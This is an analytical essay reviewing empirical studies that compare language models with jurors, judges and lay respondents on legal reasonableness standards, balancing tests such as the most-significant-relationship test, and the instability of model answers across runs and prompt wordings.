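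### Simulated jurors

A model trained on legal textbooks can recite Hand's formula, but that is little evidence of how it would decide a case. If it sees two versions of a case side by side, it may also infer which difference the experimenter is testing. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, avoided this second problem by giving a model each case in a separate session, with no memory of the others, and comparing the average answers to different versions. In some sessions, the model played an invented person, such as a 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education who leans Democrat. Arbel repeated three published experiments this way, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions in all.

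One was Jaeger's first experiment, which Arbel put to seven models. The figures show how far each change moved the negligence score.

| | People | Models playing invented people |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution common instead of rare | 4.98 | 9.71 |
| Precaution worth its cost instead of too expensive | 1.11 | 4.41 |

Custom influenced judgments more than cost did, both for people and for six of the seven models (the exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro). But custom influenced the models' judgments about twice as strongly as people's, and cost influenced them about four times as strongly.

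Arbel offers two explanations for why the models respond to cost. They may have learned from legal writing that cost ought to matter, or people may care about cost too and Jaeger's sample was too small to show it. Jaeger's second experiment counts against the second explanation, since people ignored cost even when the difference was enormous. The models seem to have learned to weigh custom as lay jurors do and, to some extent, cost as law students do.

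Jaeger's article includes his cases and results, so some models may have been trained on the finding they were supposed to reproduce. Using separate sessions doesn't remove that problem. Memorization could help explain why custom had the larger effect, but it doesn't explain well why the effect of cost was four times the published one.

The second experiment was about lies and consent. A lie is material if it concerns something that matters to the person deceived, as when a seller lies about a car's accident record to a buyer who would have walked away had she known. That buyer still meant to buy a car. A man who signs a sales contract because someone tells him it is a receipt is instead deceived about the essence of the transaction. In the original research, people thought that lies about essence undermined consent more, even though they judged that material lies had more impact on the person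 deceived. The models Arbel tested reproduced this paradox.

In the third experiment, on contracts, the models judged hidden fees to be more enforceable than fair, as ordinary consumers do. The models' judgments were closer to those of consumers than to those of elite legal professionals.

Arbel calls a model aligned with people if its judgments shift in the same direction as theirs when the facts change. This is a sensible way to find out which facts affect a model's judgments, but the test is easy to pass, since a model's judgments can shift four times as much as people's and still count as aligned. Arbel likewise concludes that models are better at identifying what matters to ordinary people than at judging how much it matters.

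### Twenty-five reasonable amounts

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) studied how much people and language models consider reasonable. They took Tobia's thirteen quantities and added twelve, such as how long the police should hold a driver at a traffic stop and how many hours a twelve-year-old can stay home alone. They asked about half of 500 people for the reasonable amount and the rest for the ideal one. They also put each question about reasonable amounts 20 times to each of 26 models from six companies. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

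The paper, from Duke University, reports these medians, among others:

| Quantity | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Likelihood that a company liable for pollution pollutes again | 50% | 30% |
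| Ban on working for a competitor (non-compete clause) | 6 months | 12 months |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models generally track human judgments and that no typical answer diverges wildly. That is fair for many of the quantities. They found no significant difference of any kind on construction delays or on how many inappropriate comments a coworker can make before someone should report them. But the conclusion is hard to accept for detention, where the models' median is nine times the human median and a randomly chosen model answer exceeds a randomly chosen human one 94% of the time. The 5% for car safety is also well under the 12.8% that Tobia's respondents took to be average, though his figure is a mean, which a few high answers can raise.

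The spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models agreed with each other more than people did. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, the median distance from the middle answer was $75 among people and zero among the models, most of which answered $50. When the question was how much notice a landlord must give before entering a flat for repairs, nearly every model answered 24 hours. The researchers had left the temperature at 1, so they had not suppressed the randomness in the models' answers.

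On at least five questions, however, the models varied more than people. The median distance for immigrant detention was 60 days among models and 8 days among people. These figures pool all 26 models, so they mix disagreement between models with variation between runs of one model. Pooling also makes the statistical tests look stronger than they are, because the answers are not independent. Six of the models are versions of Claude and five are versions of Gemini, and 20 answers from one model are less independent than answers from 20 people.

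### One number for a variable standard

A model can match the typical human answer and still misrepresent the standard. Suppose that three of ten people think a landlord should give 12 hours' notice, four think 24 and three think 48. A model that always answers 24 hours matches the median. If a landlord gives 30 hours' notice and the tenant sues, three of the ten people would find the notice too short, but by the model's answer it is always long enough. A landlord who relied on the model would think he was certain to win, when he only has a good chance.

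Patel and colleagues describe such uniform answers as treating a legal standard like a rule. For example, 24 hours might be ample notice for repainting a hallway but far too long for a burst pipe. A model that says 24 hours in both cases is treating the standard as a rule. Patel and colleagues' results support their description only in part, because the Duke prompts did not include circumstances that could be varied. The prompts also told the models to give only a number, so a model could not reply that the answer depends on the repair.

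Someone who reads the question about landlords probably pictures a particular flat, perhaps her own, and a particular reason for the visit. If so, people's answers vary partly because they imagine different cases, and they might agree more if they all had the same facts. Patel and colleagues chose short prompts because earlier surveys used them and ordinary users are likely to ask such questions. A test of legal judgment would have to add facts, change them one at a time and check whether the answer changes as it should.

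Some of the uniformity may come from the models' knowledge of the law. The training data probably contain answers to some of the questions, though Patel and colleagues think this unlikely. California law, for example, presumes that 24 hours is reasonable notice from a landlord. Federal immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove a person after a final order, with detention during that time, and the models' median answer was also 90 days. This could be a coincidence, and the models' answers varied widely, but a model that had learned the statute would give the same number.

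### Whose answers the models resemble

Patel and colleagues count the models' answer of 90 days, along with the longer traffic stops and longer waits for trial, as a sign that models favor the government. The 90 days would be poor evidence of this if the models were recalling the statute. The researchers also see a lean toward corporations in the longer non-compete clauses and the smaller share of profits for safety.

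Other answers from the same study point the opposite way. The models let a city charge less for a demonstration permit than people did, and they tolerated fewer data breaches at a technology company. The pollution question is ambiguous. If 30% is a forecast, the models trusted the company more than people did. If it is the highest risk of a repeat the models would accept, they were stricter than people. Patel and colleagues call the result preliminary and say they did not design the questions to detect such leanings.

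They also compared the models with groups of respondents. They treated each group's 25 answers as one pattern and calculated its cosine similarity to the models' pattern. Cosine similarity is 1 when two patterns have the same shape. The models' answers were closer to those of men than women, white respondents than others, people aged 45 or over than younger people, and people with a bachelor's degree than those without.

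The differences are small. Average similarity differed most by education, at 0.706 for graduates and 0.687 for everyone else, and least by gender, at 0.702 for men and 0.695 for women. These averages come from thousands of simulated sets of answers. If you drew one set from each group, a graduate's would be closer to the models than a non-graduate's about 57% of the time, and a man's would be closer than a woman's about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. All four differences are statistically significant, but with thousands of simulated draws even a trivial difference would be. The number of real people was much smaller, and only about a quarter of them were not white.

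The groups also agreed with each other on most questions, so a model's answers could rarely favor one group's view over another's. Patel and colleagues found significant differences between groups of people on only three of the 25 questions. Graduates thought higher attorney's fees were reasonable, and men gave higher figures for interest rates and permit prices. On attorney's fees, every family of models was closer to the graduates. A consistent bias of this size would rarely change the answer in a single case, but it could still matter if courts or companies used the same models in very many cases.

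### When lay opinion is the measure

Whether matching lay opinion counts as success depends on the legal question. In negligence, it nearly does. American law leaves the decision to the jury when reasonable people could disagree about whether someone took enough care, so ordinary members of the community set the level of care they expect from each other. A model that judged such cases as laypeople do would get something right that a model trained only on Hand's formula would miss.

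A survey answer differs from a verdict because jurors hear witnesses, receive instructions and argue with each other before they decide, and survey respondents do not. Someone who finds a company negligent even though the precaution was rare and not worth its cost may also be imposing strict liability, which the jury instruction does not permit. A model that copied this habit would misapply the test even though its answers matched people's.

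In other areas, the court sets the standard. English judges traditionally call the reasonable man "the man on the Clapham omnibus." In a 2014 British Supreme Court case, Lord Reed wrote that evidence from actual bus passengers about what they would have done is irrelevant, because the reasonable man is a legal standard that the court applies. American antitrust law forbids "unreasonable" restraints of trade, but as Patel and colleagues note, it does not aim to follow ordinary citizens' views of competition. Statute and constitutional law likewise determine how long immigrants may be detained, so the 10 days that people gave is not a benchmark. A model that moved closer to that answer could be moving away from the law.

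The contract experiment shows how a model's advice can go wrong. Suppose a court would refuse to enforce a particular hidden fee. A customer who shares the common belief that whatever she signed is binding will probably pay it. If she asks a model whose answers reflect the same belief, it will wrongly advise her to pay because it agrees with lay opinion.

Arbel wants judges to consult models somewhat as they consult dictionaries, to check their own intuitions about ordinary people, and does not propose that models decide cases. His example is *Leonard v. PepsiCo* (1999), in which a television advertisement offered a fighter jet in exchange for Pepsi points. Judge Wood ruled that no reasonable person would have taken this for a real offer, and Arbel suggests that a simulation of the teenagers the advertisement was aimed at might have made her less confident. But the judge needed to know roughly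 how many viewers would have taken the offer seriously. Arbel's experiments checked whether models shift in the same direction as people when the facts change, and in the negligence experiment the size of the shift was wrong by a factor of two to four.

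## Balancing tests and judicial discretion

A balancing test lists the factors a judge should consider. That is more guidance than jurors get when they decide whether someone took reasonable care, since they have little to go on beyond the word "reasonable". But the test rarely specifies how much each factor counts, so judges who agree on every fact can still reach opposite results.

### A list without weights

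*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) began after the US government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits following a review of his file. He could have a hearing later, but he argued that the Constitution entitled him to one before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court weighed three factors. The first was the private interest at stake. The second was the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it. The third was the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

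One can write this test as an inequality, much like Hand's formula for negligence. Suppose an earlier hearing lowers the chance of a wrongful cut-off from p₀ to p₁, a wrongful cut-off costs the recipient L, and a hearing costs the government C. The government then owes the recipient an earlier hearing if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

If the hearing lowers the risk from 10% to 6% and a wrongful cut-off does $20,000 of harm, the hearing prevents $800 of harm on average. The hearing costs $1,000, so it isn't worth holding. If the harm is $40,000, the hearing prevents $1,600 of harm on average, and the government has to hold it.

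The Court used no such figures. The majority held that a later hearing was enough, reasoning that people on disability benefits often have other support because these benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on need. Justice Brennan replied in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home and the whole family was sleeping in one bed. The majority and Brennan disagreed about L in the inequality, and the list of factors does not specify whether L is the typical recipient's loss or Eldridge's own.

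The "most significant relationship" test leaves a similar gap. When an accident has links to two states with different laws, many American courts apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the accident and the parties. The test comes from the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, which lists four contacts to consider: where the injury happened, where the conduct that caused it happened, where the parties live, and where any relationship between them is centered.

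Suppose two friends from Nebraska set out on a trip together and crash in Kansas. The injury and the driving point to Kansas, while their homes and their friendship point to Nebraska. Counting gives a tie. If w stands for the weight of a contact, Nebraska law applies when

w(homes) + w(relationship) > w(injury) + w(conduct),

but the Restatement gives no values for these weights, which depend on the legal issue. For damages, an official comment offers a hint. If both parties live in the same state, that state is likely to have the most significant relationship, particularly if their relationship is centered there too.

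The word "likely" lets judges make exceptions. In *Peters v. Peters*, a couple from New York had an accident in Hawaii, and the Hawaii court applied Hawaii law, partly because the insurer of their rental car would have expected it. Critics think this freedom allows bias. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* cites a prediction that judges will use such open-ended tests to favor plaintiffs, among others.

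### Sixty-one judges and one car accident

To test whether law or sympathy drives such decisions, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges a file on an invented accident. A man was driving when a crash severely injured his friend, and an earlier judge had valued her pain, disfigurement and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law at the time capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap, so applying Kansas law would reduce that amount by $500,000.

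The researchers varied three things, the first of which was whether the court sat in Wyoming or in South Dakota, where Rodgers had moved after the accident. In such disputes, a federal court applies the law that the courts of its own state would apply. Clopton calls this the Klaxon rule in *Horizontal Choice of Law in Federal Court*. Wyoming has a rule that the law of the place of the accident applies, while South Dakota uses a standard, the most significant relationship test.

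The second was geography. Either the accident happened in Kansas and both friends lived in Nebraska, or the reverse. The third was sympathy. Details in the file, such as work as a paramedic or as a drug dealer, made either Parker or Rodgers more likeable.

The three variables had two options each, which made eight versions of the case. Each judge had 50 minutes to decide one version, with briefs from both sides and the full text of the cited law. Klerman and Spamann had decided in advance which answer was correct for each version. For Wyoming it was the law of the place of the accident, and for South Dakota it was the law of the state where both friends lived.

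In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 the same files and ran each version 25 times, for a total of 200 runs. GPT-5 gave the designated answer every time, while the judges gave it 52% of the time. Each row of the table combines the two sympathy versions.

| Court | Accident | Friends' home | Designated answer | Judges who gave it | GPT-5 runs that gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
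| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas | Nebraska | Cap | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming (rule) | Nebraska | Kansas | No cap | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Kansas | Nebraska | No cap | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska | Kansas | Cap | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

Comparing GPT-5's 100% with the judges' 52% slightly exaggerates the gap, because 48 of the 61 judges got the harder South Dakota files, while GPT-5's runs were spread evenly across the eight versions. If all versions count equally, the judges' rate is 61%. GPT-5's 200 runs are also repeated answers to eight texts, only four of which involve the standard. Posner and Saran accept that such runs describe one model's average behavior and do not represent 200 different judges.

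The judges gave the designated answer in 10 of 13 cases under the rule and 22 of 48 under the standard. This difference fits the common belief that rules constrain judges more than standards do, but only 13 judges applied the rule. Klerman and Spamann (2021) called the evidence on this point "stronger" in a draft of their article but weak at best in the published version. Sympathy had no detectable effect on either the judges or GPT-5.

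### Why the judges departed from the designated answer

Only 31% of the judges applied the cap, although it was the designated answer for 46% of them. This pattern was not statistically significant, but Posner and Saran suggest that many judges find it unjust to deny a badly injured person full compensation, whether or not they like her. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down caps of this kind, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment ended.

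Posner and Saran also argue that a standard gives judges more room to avoid the cap. Among judges whose file called for the cap, 3 of 5 applied it under the rule and 6 of 23 under the standard, which fits their argument, but the numbers are again small. Both of the Wyoming judges who refused to apply the cap relied on a "public policy exception" to the rule, so judges could avoid the cap even under a rule. Aversion to the cap also can't explain why the nine South Dakota judges applied it when the designated answer was full compensation.

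A mistake about where the two friends lived explains more of the departures from the designated answer. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from it, 14 wrote that the friends lived in different states. They used the friends' homes at the time of the lawsuit, but the test depends on where the friends lived at the time of the accident. If the friends had lived in different states then, the place of the accident would have been a sensible choice, so these judges may have weighed the contacts competently after getting one wrong.

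GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran had tested first, made the same mistake. It gave the designated answer in 90% of runs, and its 21 errors all came in South Dakota cases where the designated answer was to apply the cap. In 12 of the 21, it treated the friends as living in different states. In 7 of the 21, it mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap in its reasons for choosing Nebraska law. None of the 17 judges who made the same choice mentioned the cap.

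Like GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro gave the designated answer in 100% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 92%, o4-mini in 79%, Llama 4 Maverick in 75%, and Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 in 50% each. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it chose the law of the friends' home state every time, which was always right in South Dakota and always wrong in Wyoming. A model can therefore get a perfect score under South Dakota's standard without weighing anything. In Wyoming, GPT-5 switched to the law of the place of the accident, so it read the applicable law, but its South Dakota answers are exactly what a fixed rule of "apply the law of the shared home" would produce.

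### If the friends had lived in different states

Klerman and Spamann designed the South Dakota files to have one answer, based on the Restatement's comment and two South Dakota Supreme Court decisions. They concede that a shared home has arguably "morphed into a rule" in South Dakota, but Posner and Saran doubt that the standard is so strict. One judge who departed from the designated answer reasoned that the crash, the car rental and most of the medical treatment were in Kansas, and that the shared home in Nebraska was trivial by comparison. The judge made no error if the standard permits that view.

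How much this matters depends on how many of the judges' 26 departures are defensible. The 14 judges who got the friends' homes wrong were mistaken on any view of the standard. If the other 12 all count as defensible, which is generous, the judges' success rate rises from 32 of 61 to 44 of 61 (72%), still below GPT-5's.

Suppose instead that Parker lives in Nebraska and Rodgers has always lived in Kansas. They work together in Nebraska, where their friendship is centered, and the crash happens in Kansas. The injury and the driving favor Kansas law, the relationship favors Nebraska law, and their homes are split between the two states. The comment about a shared home no longer applies. Kansas has a reason to protect its resident from a large award, and Nebraska has a reason to see its resident compensated. For personal injuries, the Restatement applies the law of the place of injury unless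 another state has a more significant relationship, and deciding whether one does still requires weighing these factors.

No one has designated a correct answer for this case, and the experiment's results do not predict how GPT-5 would decide it. If it chose Kansas in all 25 runs, it might be applying the presumption soundly, or it might be treating an open question as settled. A 15 to 10 split might reflect a close case or just chance, since models do change their answers on hard appeals. A researcher could still test whether the model weighs the contacts by changing the location of one contact at a time. If the friendship were centered in Kansas instead, for example, a model that weighs the contacts should become more likely to choose Kansas.

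### Protesters, traffic and the European Court

Court decisions in cases where the balance is open can serve as reference answers. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) had seven models predict how the European Court of Human Rights would decide 13 complaints about freedom of assembly. The Court asks in stages whether the state interfered with an assembly, whether the law allowed the interference, whether its aim was legitimate, and whether it was "necessary in a democratic society". The last stage requires balancing, for instance weighing a demonstration against the smooth flow of traffic.

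The models predicted the outcome correctly about 73% of the time when given only a short summary of the facts. The Court finds a violation in most of its judgments, so a program that always answered "violation" might also have done well. Describing the stages of the analysis in the prompt raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This would be expected if the difficulty lies in weighing the considerations, since a list of stages doesn't specify how much each consideration should count.

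Material on how the Court had decided earlier cases helped more. Adding relevant passages from the Court's guide to its case law raised accuracy by 7 points on average. In the most elaborate version, GPT-5 turned the material into an outline of questions and precedents, and accuracy reached about 96%. The outline labeled each issue as critical, important or routine, so GPT-5 had already done part of the weighing for the other models, even though the outline contained no predictions.

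These gains need careful interpretation. Engel and colleagues chose the 13 cases because the Court decided them after the training data of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 ended, but the other models, including the one that wrote the outlines, may have seen some of the decisions. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 therefore provide the most reliable test. With the plain passages, their accuracy rose from 77% and 64%, respectively, to 100%, and the outline gave no further improvement. However, the guide dates from 2025, and if it discusses any of the 13 judgments, a model could have found the answer there. The passages also lowered accuracy for one model, GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, from 85% to 54%.

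Engel and colleagues present legal doctrine as a constraint on machine judges. Human judges care about promotion and reputation and models don't, but both have to justify their decisions in doctrinal terms. The results support the narrower claim that models predict a court's decisions better when they are given what it has said, but they don't show that the written justification controls the outcome. A combined score for the quality of the answer and the retrieved material was only a modest predictor of correct outcomes, and with the plain passages the link largely disappeared.

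### A sympathetic general

In the car accident experiment, judges departed from a standard for reasons that are hard to identify. The reason was clearer in an earlier experiment. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 federal judges the war crimes appeal described in the first section. The defendant either regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The researchers also varied whether a precedent supported conviction or reversal. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so the judges had discretion over whether to follow it.

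In an experiment in which judges reviewed a conviction, the rates at which they upheld it differed by 45 percentage points between a more sympathetic and a less sympathetic defendant. The precedent they were given had no detectable effect, although law professors had predicted that it would matter more than the defendant's character. Spamann and Klöhn (2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students at elite law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* and found that the students' decisions varied with the precedent and not with sympathy for the defendant.

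GPT-4o behaved like the students in Posner and Saran's replication. A precedent for reversal lowered its rate of upholding convictions by 22 percentage points, while changing the defendant moved the rate by 6, which was not statistically significant. Posner and Saran call a judge "formalist" if he or she follows the law regardless of influences like the change of defendant. The term fits GPT-4o only loosely, since it still upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent pointed to reversal.

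Posner and Saran tried to make the model decide more like the judges. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the general's later good works and dismissed them. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, who takes moral and practical consequences into account, it upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons. Only one prompt, which asked the model to assess the trial judgment as a legal scholar, produced a sympathy effect. Posner and Saran say this made it more like a human judge, but by their own description the effect was in the wrong direction, because the model was more likely to approve the conviction of the sympathetic defendant.

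Results for other models were mixed. Some showed a sympathy effect when they received all the documents in full. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries they prepared for GPT-4o removed the subtle cues about character. That can't be right, because the cues were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

### Error or good judging

Formalists hold that judges should decide by legal rules, the facts and precedent. On that view, GPT-5 did better than the judges in the accident case. Legal realists reply that doctrine has never been the only influence on judges. Many realists think this is partly good, because it lets judges avoid results that a rule's authors would not have wanted or that the public would not accept.

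Posner and Saran take seriously the realist worry that, if small departures from doctrine keep the law tolerable, a judge that never departs from it could do harm. They discuss a 2018 study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. A statistical model predicted that risk better than the judges did, and using it could have cut jailing by about 42% without increasing crime. A formalist would say that the judges undermined the law by considering how serious the crime was. A realist could answer that legal systems normally soften incomplete statutes in this way.

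The realist defense is stronger in the damages cap case than in the general's case. A judge who thinks caps are unjust applies that principle to every victim, likeable or not, and can state it in an opinion. The general's appeal concerns what help he gave and to whom, so favoring him because he later showed remorse is harder to defend. The judges did not mention his character in their reasons, so the losing side could not have challenged its influence.

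Posner and Saran also argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, because it decides like a law student and nobody thinks that students make better judges. In University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on an April 2026 lecture, Posner asks, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But students lack experience in running a trial or assessing a witness, and the experiment tested neither skill. They could be worse judges overall and still be better at ignoring a defendant's charm.

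Posner's other explanation for the models' formalism is that they learn from what he calls the "official story" of law. Judges write opinions as though doctrine alone had decided the case, and a model trained on those opinions learns to decide by doctrine alone. If so, a model that fully matched judges would have to decide partly on moral or political grounds and then write an opinion that left those grounds out. Posner and Saran doubt that a democracy would accept such a judge.

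In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), Volokh argues that a program that decides cases should be judged by the opinions it writes, regardless of its inner process. He proposes a blind comparison in which expert evaluators read opinions by the program and by, say, ten average human judges. The program is good enough to decide cases if its opinions persuade the evaluators at least as often as the average judge's do. He argues that it is unfair to demand a true account of its reasoning from a machine, because human judges often can't say why they reached a result either. He would begin with arbitration, where the parties can consent. The American Arbitration Association has since developed an AI arbitration platform.

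Volokh's criterion is whether an opinion convinces evaluators that its result is correct, not just whether they admire it. Volokh considers it an advantage that this criterion works for both rules and standards. In a close balancing test, though, whether an opinion passes may depend on who evaluates it. In the revised accident case, an opinion for Nebraska could convince evaluators who care most about compensation, while an opinion for Kansas could convince those who care most about predictability. A program that gave both panels the same opinion could therefore pass with one and fail with the other.

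Posner doubts that machines will replace judges, partly because courts are part of a larger system of appeals and political pressures. For close calls, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". Because this is a preference about who should hold power, accuracy scores cannot refute it.

Sheppard (2021), in *The Reasonableness Machine*, examines how automation would affect the legal standards themselves. He compares five readings of the reasonable person test by how easily a computer could apply them and how well they fit existing law. Formulas such as Hand's are comparatively easy to automate, while a reading based on social conventions fits the law better but needs far more data. He therefore expects people who want automation to favor the formulas, even if these depart somewhat from what the law now means.

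Sheppard wrote before today's chatbots, which accept a standard in ordinary words and so reduce the need to turn it into a formula first. But if GPT-5 always treats a shared home as decisive, and courts rely on GPT-5, then "most significant relationship" will in practice mean "shared home" for damages, even in cases like *Peters* where a court might have found a reason to decide otherwise.

Sheppard identifies another drawback of replacing jurors with a machine, one that remains whichever reading is chosen. He argues that judges give jurors little instruction on reasonable care, and rarely overrule them, because jury service lets citizens take part in government and obliges them to give each other reasons. A machine would end that participation and exchange of reasons, however good its verdicts were. This drawback does not arise in choice-of-law disputes, which a judge decides without a jury.

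## Why the same hard case gets different answers

In a close case, a model may name a different winner when someone runs the same prompt again. Its answer can also change when someone words the question differently, even if the law and the facts are the same, or when one side argues better or has the last argument. Of these, only a better argument is a good reason for a judge to change her mind.

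### The same prompt, run again

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) compares leading models to James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench after he settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin. The study used 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented, so experienced judges had disagreed about who should win. OpenAI's o1 model reduced each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of arguments for each side, with instructions to make both sides equally strong. It also changed the names, because models have almost certainly seen the original decisions in training. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme then asked three models each question 20 times, with the temperature set to 0 and every other available setting chosen to reduce randomness.

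A model's stability on a question is the share of runs that give its most common answer. If 14 of 20 runs favor one party and 6 favor the other, stability is 14/20 = 70%. With only two possible answers, stability can't fall below 50%. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call a model unstable on a question if its stability is below 100%.

| Model | Questions on which it was unstable | Agreement with the court |
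|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

A model counts as unstable on a question whether its 20 runs split 19 to 1 or 10 to 10. Gemini was unstable on half the questions, but on many of them, as with GPT-4o, its stability was just under 100%. Twenty runs can also miss instability. If a model gives the rarer answer once in 20 runs on average, all 20 runs will still agree about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

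Nobody outside the companies can say for certain why answers vary at temperature 0. One likely cause is rounding, which can make a total differ very slightly when a computer adds the same numbers in a different order. The order may depend on the server and its load. If two possible next words are almost equally probable, that slight difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the analysis builds on that word. A low temperature doesn't guarantee stable answers. The o1 model, whose temperature users could not lower from 1, was unstable on 14 of 50 questions, a smaller share than GPT-4o at temperature 0.

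A legal expert read pairs of answers in which one model had reached opposite results on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments or interests differently. One question concerned a limit on commercial speech. The limit had to be no more extensive than necessary to serve the state's interest, and all three models found that it met this condition in some runs but not in others. A lawyer who checked a single answer for mistakes would therefore not learn that another run might reach the opposite result.

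Instability is a poor sign that a case is hard. All 500 questions had divided appeals judges, yet Claude gave the same answer all 20 times on nearly nine in ten of them. The models were also mostly unstable on different questions, although all three were unstable on 24, compared with about 11.5 expected by chance if their instability were unrelated.

The models agreed with the court close to 50% of the time, as they would by guessing. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report that GPT-4o and Claude did slightly better than chance and Gemini worse, with a margin of error of about one point. But they count 20 answers to the same question as if they came from 20 different questions. With 500 questions, the margin is closer to four points, so none of the three models clearly differed from guessing. The design also makes it hard to agree with the court, because summaries that give both sides equally strong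 arguments may leave out whatever persuaded the majority. The models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, so they shared some preferences that had little to do with how the courts ruled.

These figures come from an earlier generation of models. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2026, and Posner and Saran still cite its 50% figure in *Silicon Formalism*, but nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 500 questions on the models of late 2026. A smaller test in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) gave models the facts and the legal issue of 15 split appeals, without either side's arguments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer to a case 97% of the time, GPT-5.1 93% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 92%, while the least consistent small model did so 71% of the time. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 200 of Posner and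 Saran's runs of the car accident case, but that case was written to have one answer.

### What a majority vote can fix

An obvious remedy is to run the prompt several times and go with the majority. Suppose a model favors the tenant in a dispute 70% of the time and the landlord 30% of the time. If five runs are independent, the chance that at least three favor the tenant is

0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.84.

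If a model gives its usual answer in 70% of independent runs, a majority vote over five runs would return that answer about 84% of the time, and a majority vote over 21 runs about 97% of the time. If the model is evenly split between two answers, adding runs will not help.

Voting across runs only makes the model's most common answer more common. If the law favors the landlord, a single run is wrong 70% of the time and the majority of five is wrong 84% of the time. Someone who sees only the winning answer also misses the most useful information in the runs, which is that the case was close for the model.

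*TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark of Korean court work, contains an extreme example of a model answering consistently without exercising judgment. Models had to mark statements about legal materials, such as summaries of rulings, as correct or incorrect. A small Korean model, A.X-3.1-Light, marked every statement correct. Its answers never changed between runs, but nearly half were wrong.

### Judges who asked a chatbot

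Judge Newsom, who had asked ChatGPT about "landscaping" in Snell's case, consulted chatbots again in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier while demanding the money in the register, and the robbery took about a minute. The federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. The court held that Deleon had, because its earlier decisions required that result. Newsom wrote separately about the ordinary meaning of the phrase.

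Newsom asked Claude the same question twice, got two slightly different answers, and was shaken. He then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each. The 30 answers largely agreed that physical restraint involves bodily force or some tangible object, which reassured him. But all 30 came from the same wording, so they could only reveal variation between runs. (Judges have also used chatbots for questions other than the meaning of words. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), an animal cruelty appeal in Washington, D.C., a dissenting judge asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in a hot car is harmful.)

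Critics of dictionaries complain that a judge can keep looking until she finds the definition she wants. Newsom saw less risk of this with chatbots, provided that judges disclose what they asked. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, citing an experiment in which Lee and Egbert put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. It answered yes 68 times, said 18 times that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and said 14 times that the answer depended on some condition.

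Waldon and colleagues then tested small wording changes on Ministral 8B, an open model. Asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, it answered that it can be. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", it answered that such work is not typically considered landscaping. They regard the added question as neutral, but it hints that the answer may be no, and a person might take the hint too. Still, a judge could easily add it without meaning to influence the answer.

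Waldon and colleagues' second example is weaker. They asked what kinds of meanings people associate with "physically restrained", and the model listed six, including an emotional one "in a broader sense". Asking for several meanings gets a longer list than asking for one, so the two answers hardly contradict each other. The exercise used one small model and one answer per prompt, and Waldon and colleagues offer it only to show that the risk exists.

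### Nine ways to ask about an insurance claim

Some of the same researchers, most of them at Georgetown University, followed this with a systematic test. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) used 138 invented insurance disputes, each with a policy excerpt and a loss that the policy might cover. In one, an accident damages a GPS device in a car, and the question is whether the device is a car "accessory". More than 1,300 people had judged these disputes in an earlier study.

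Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models the same legal question about each dispute, worded in nine ways. Some versions only changed "yes or no" to "no or yes", or reversed the order of two options. Others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the customer was covered, or with a statement that he was not. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same judgment under all nine wordings.

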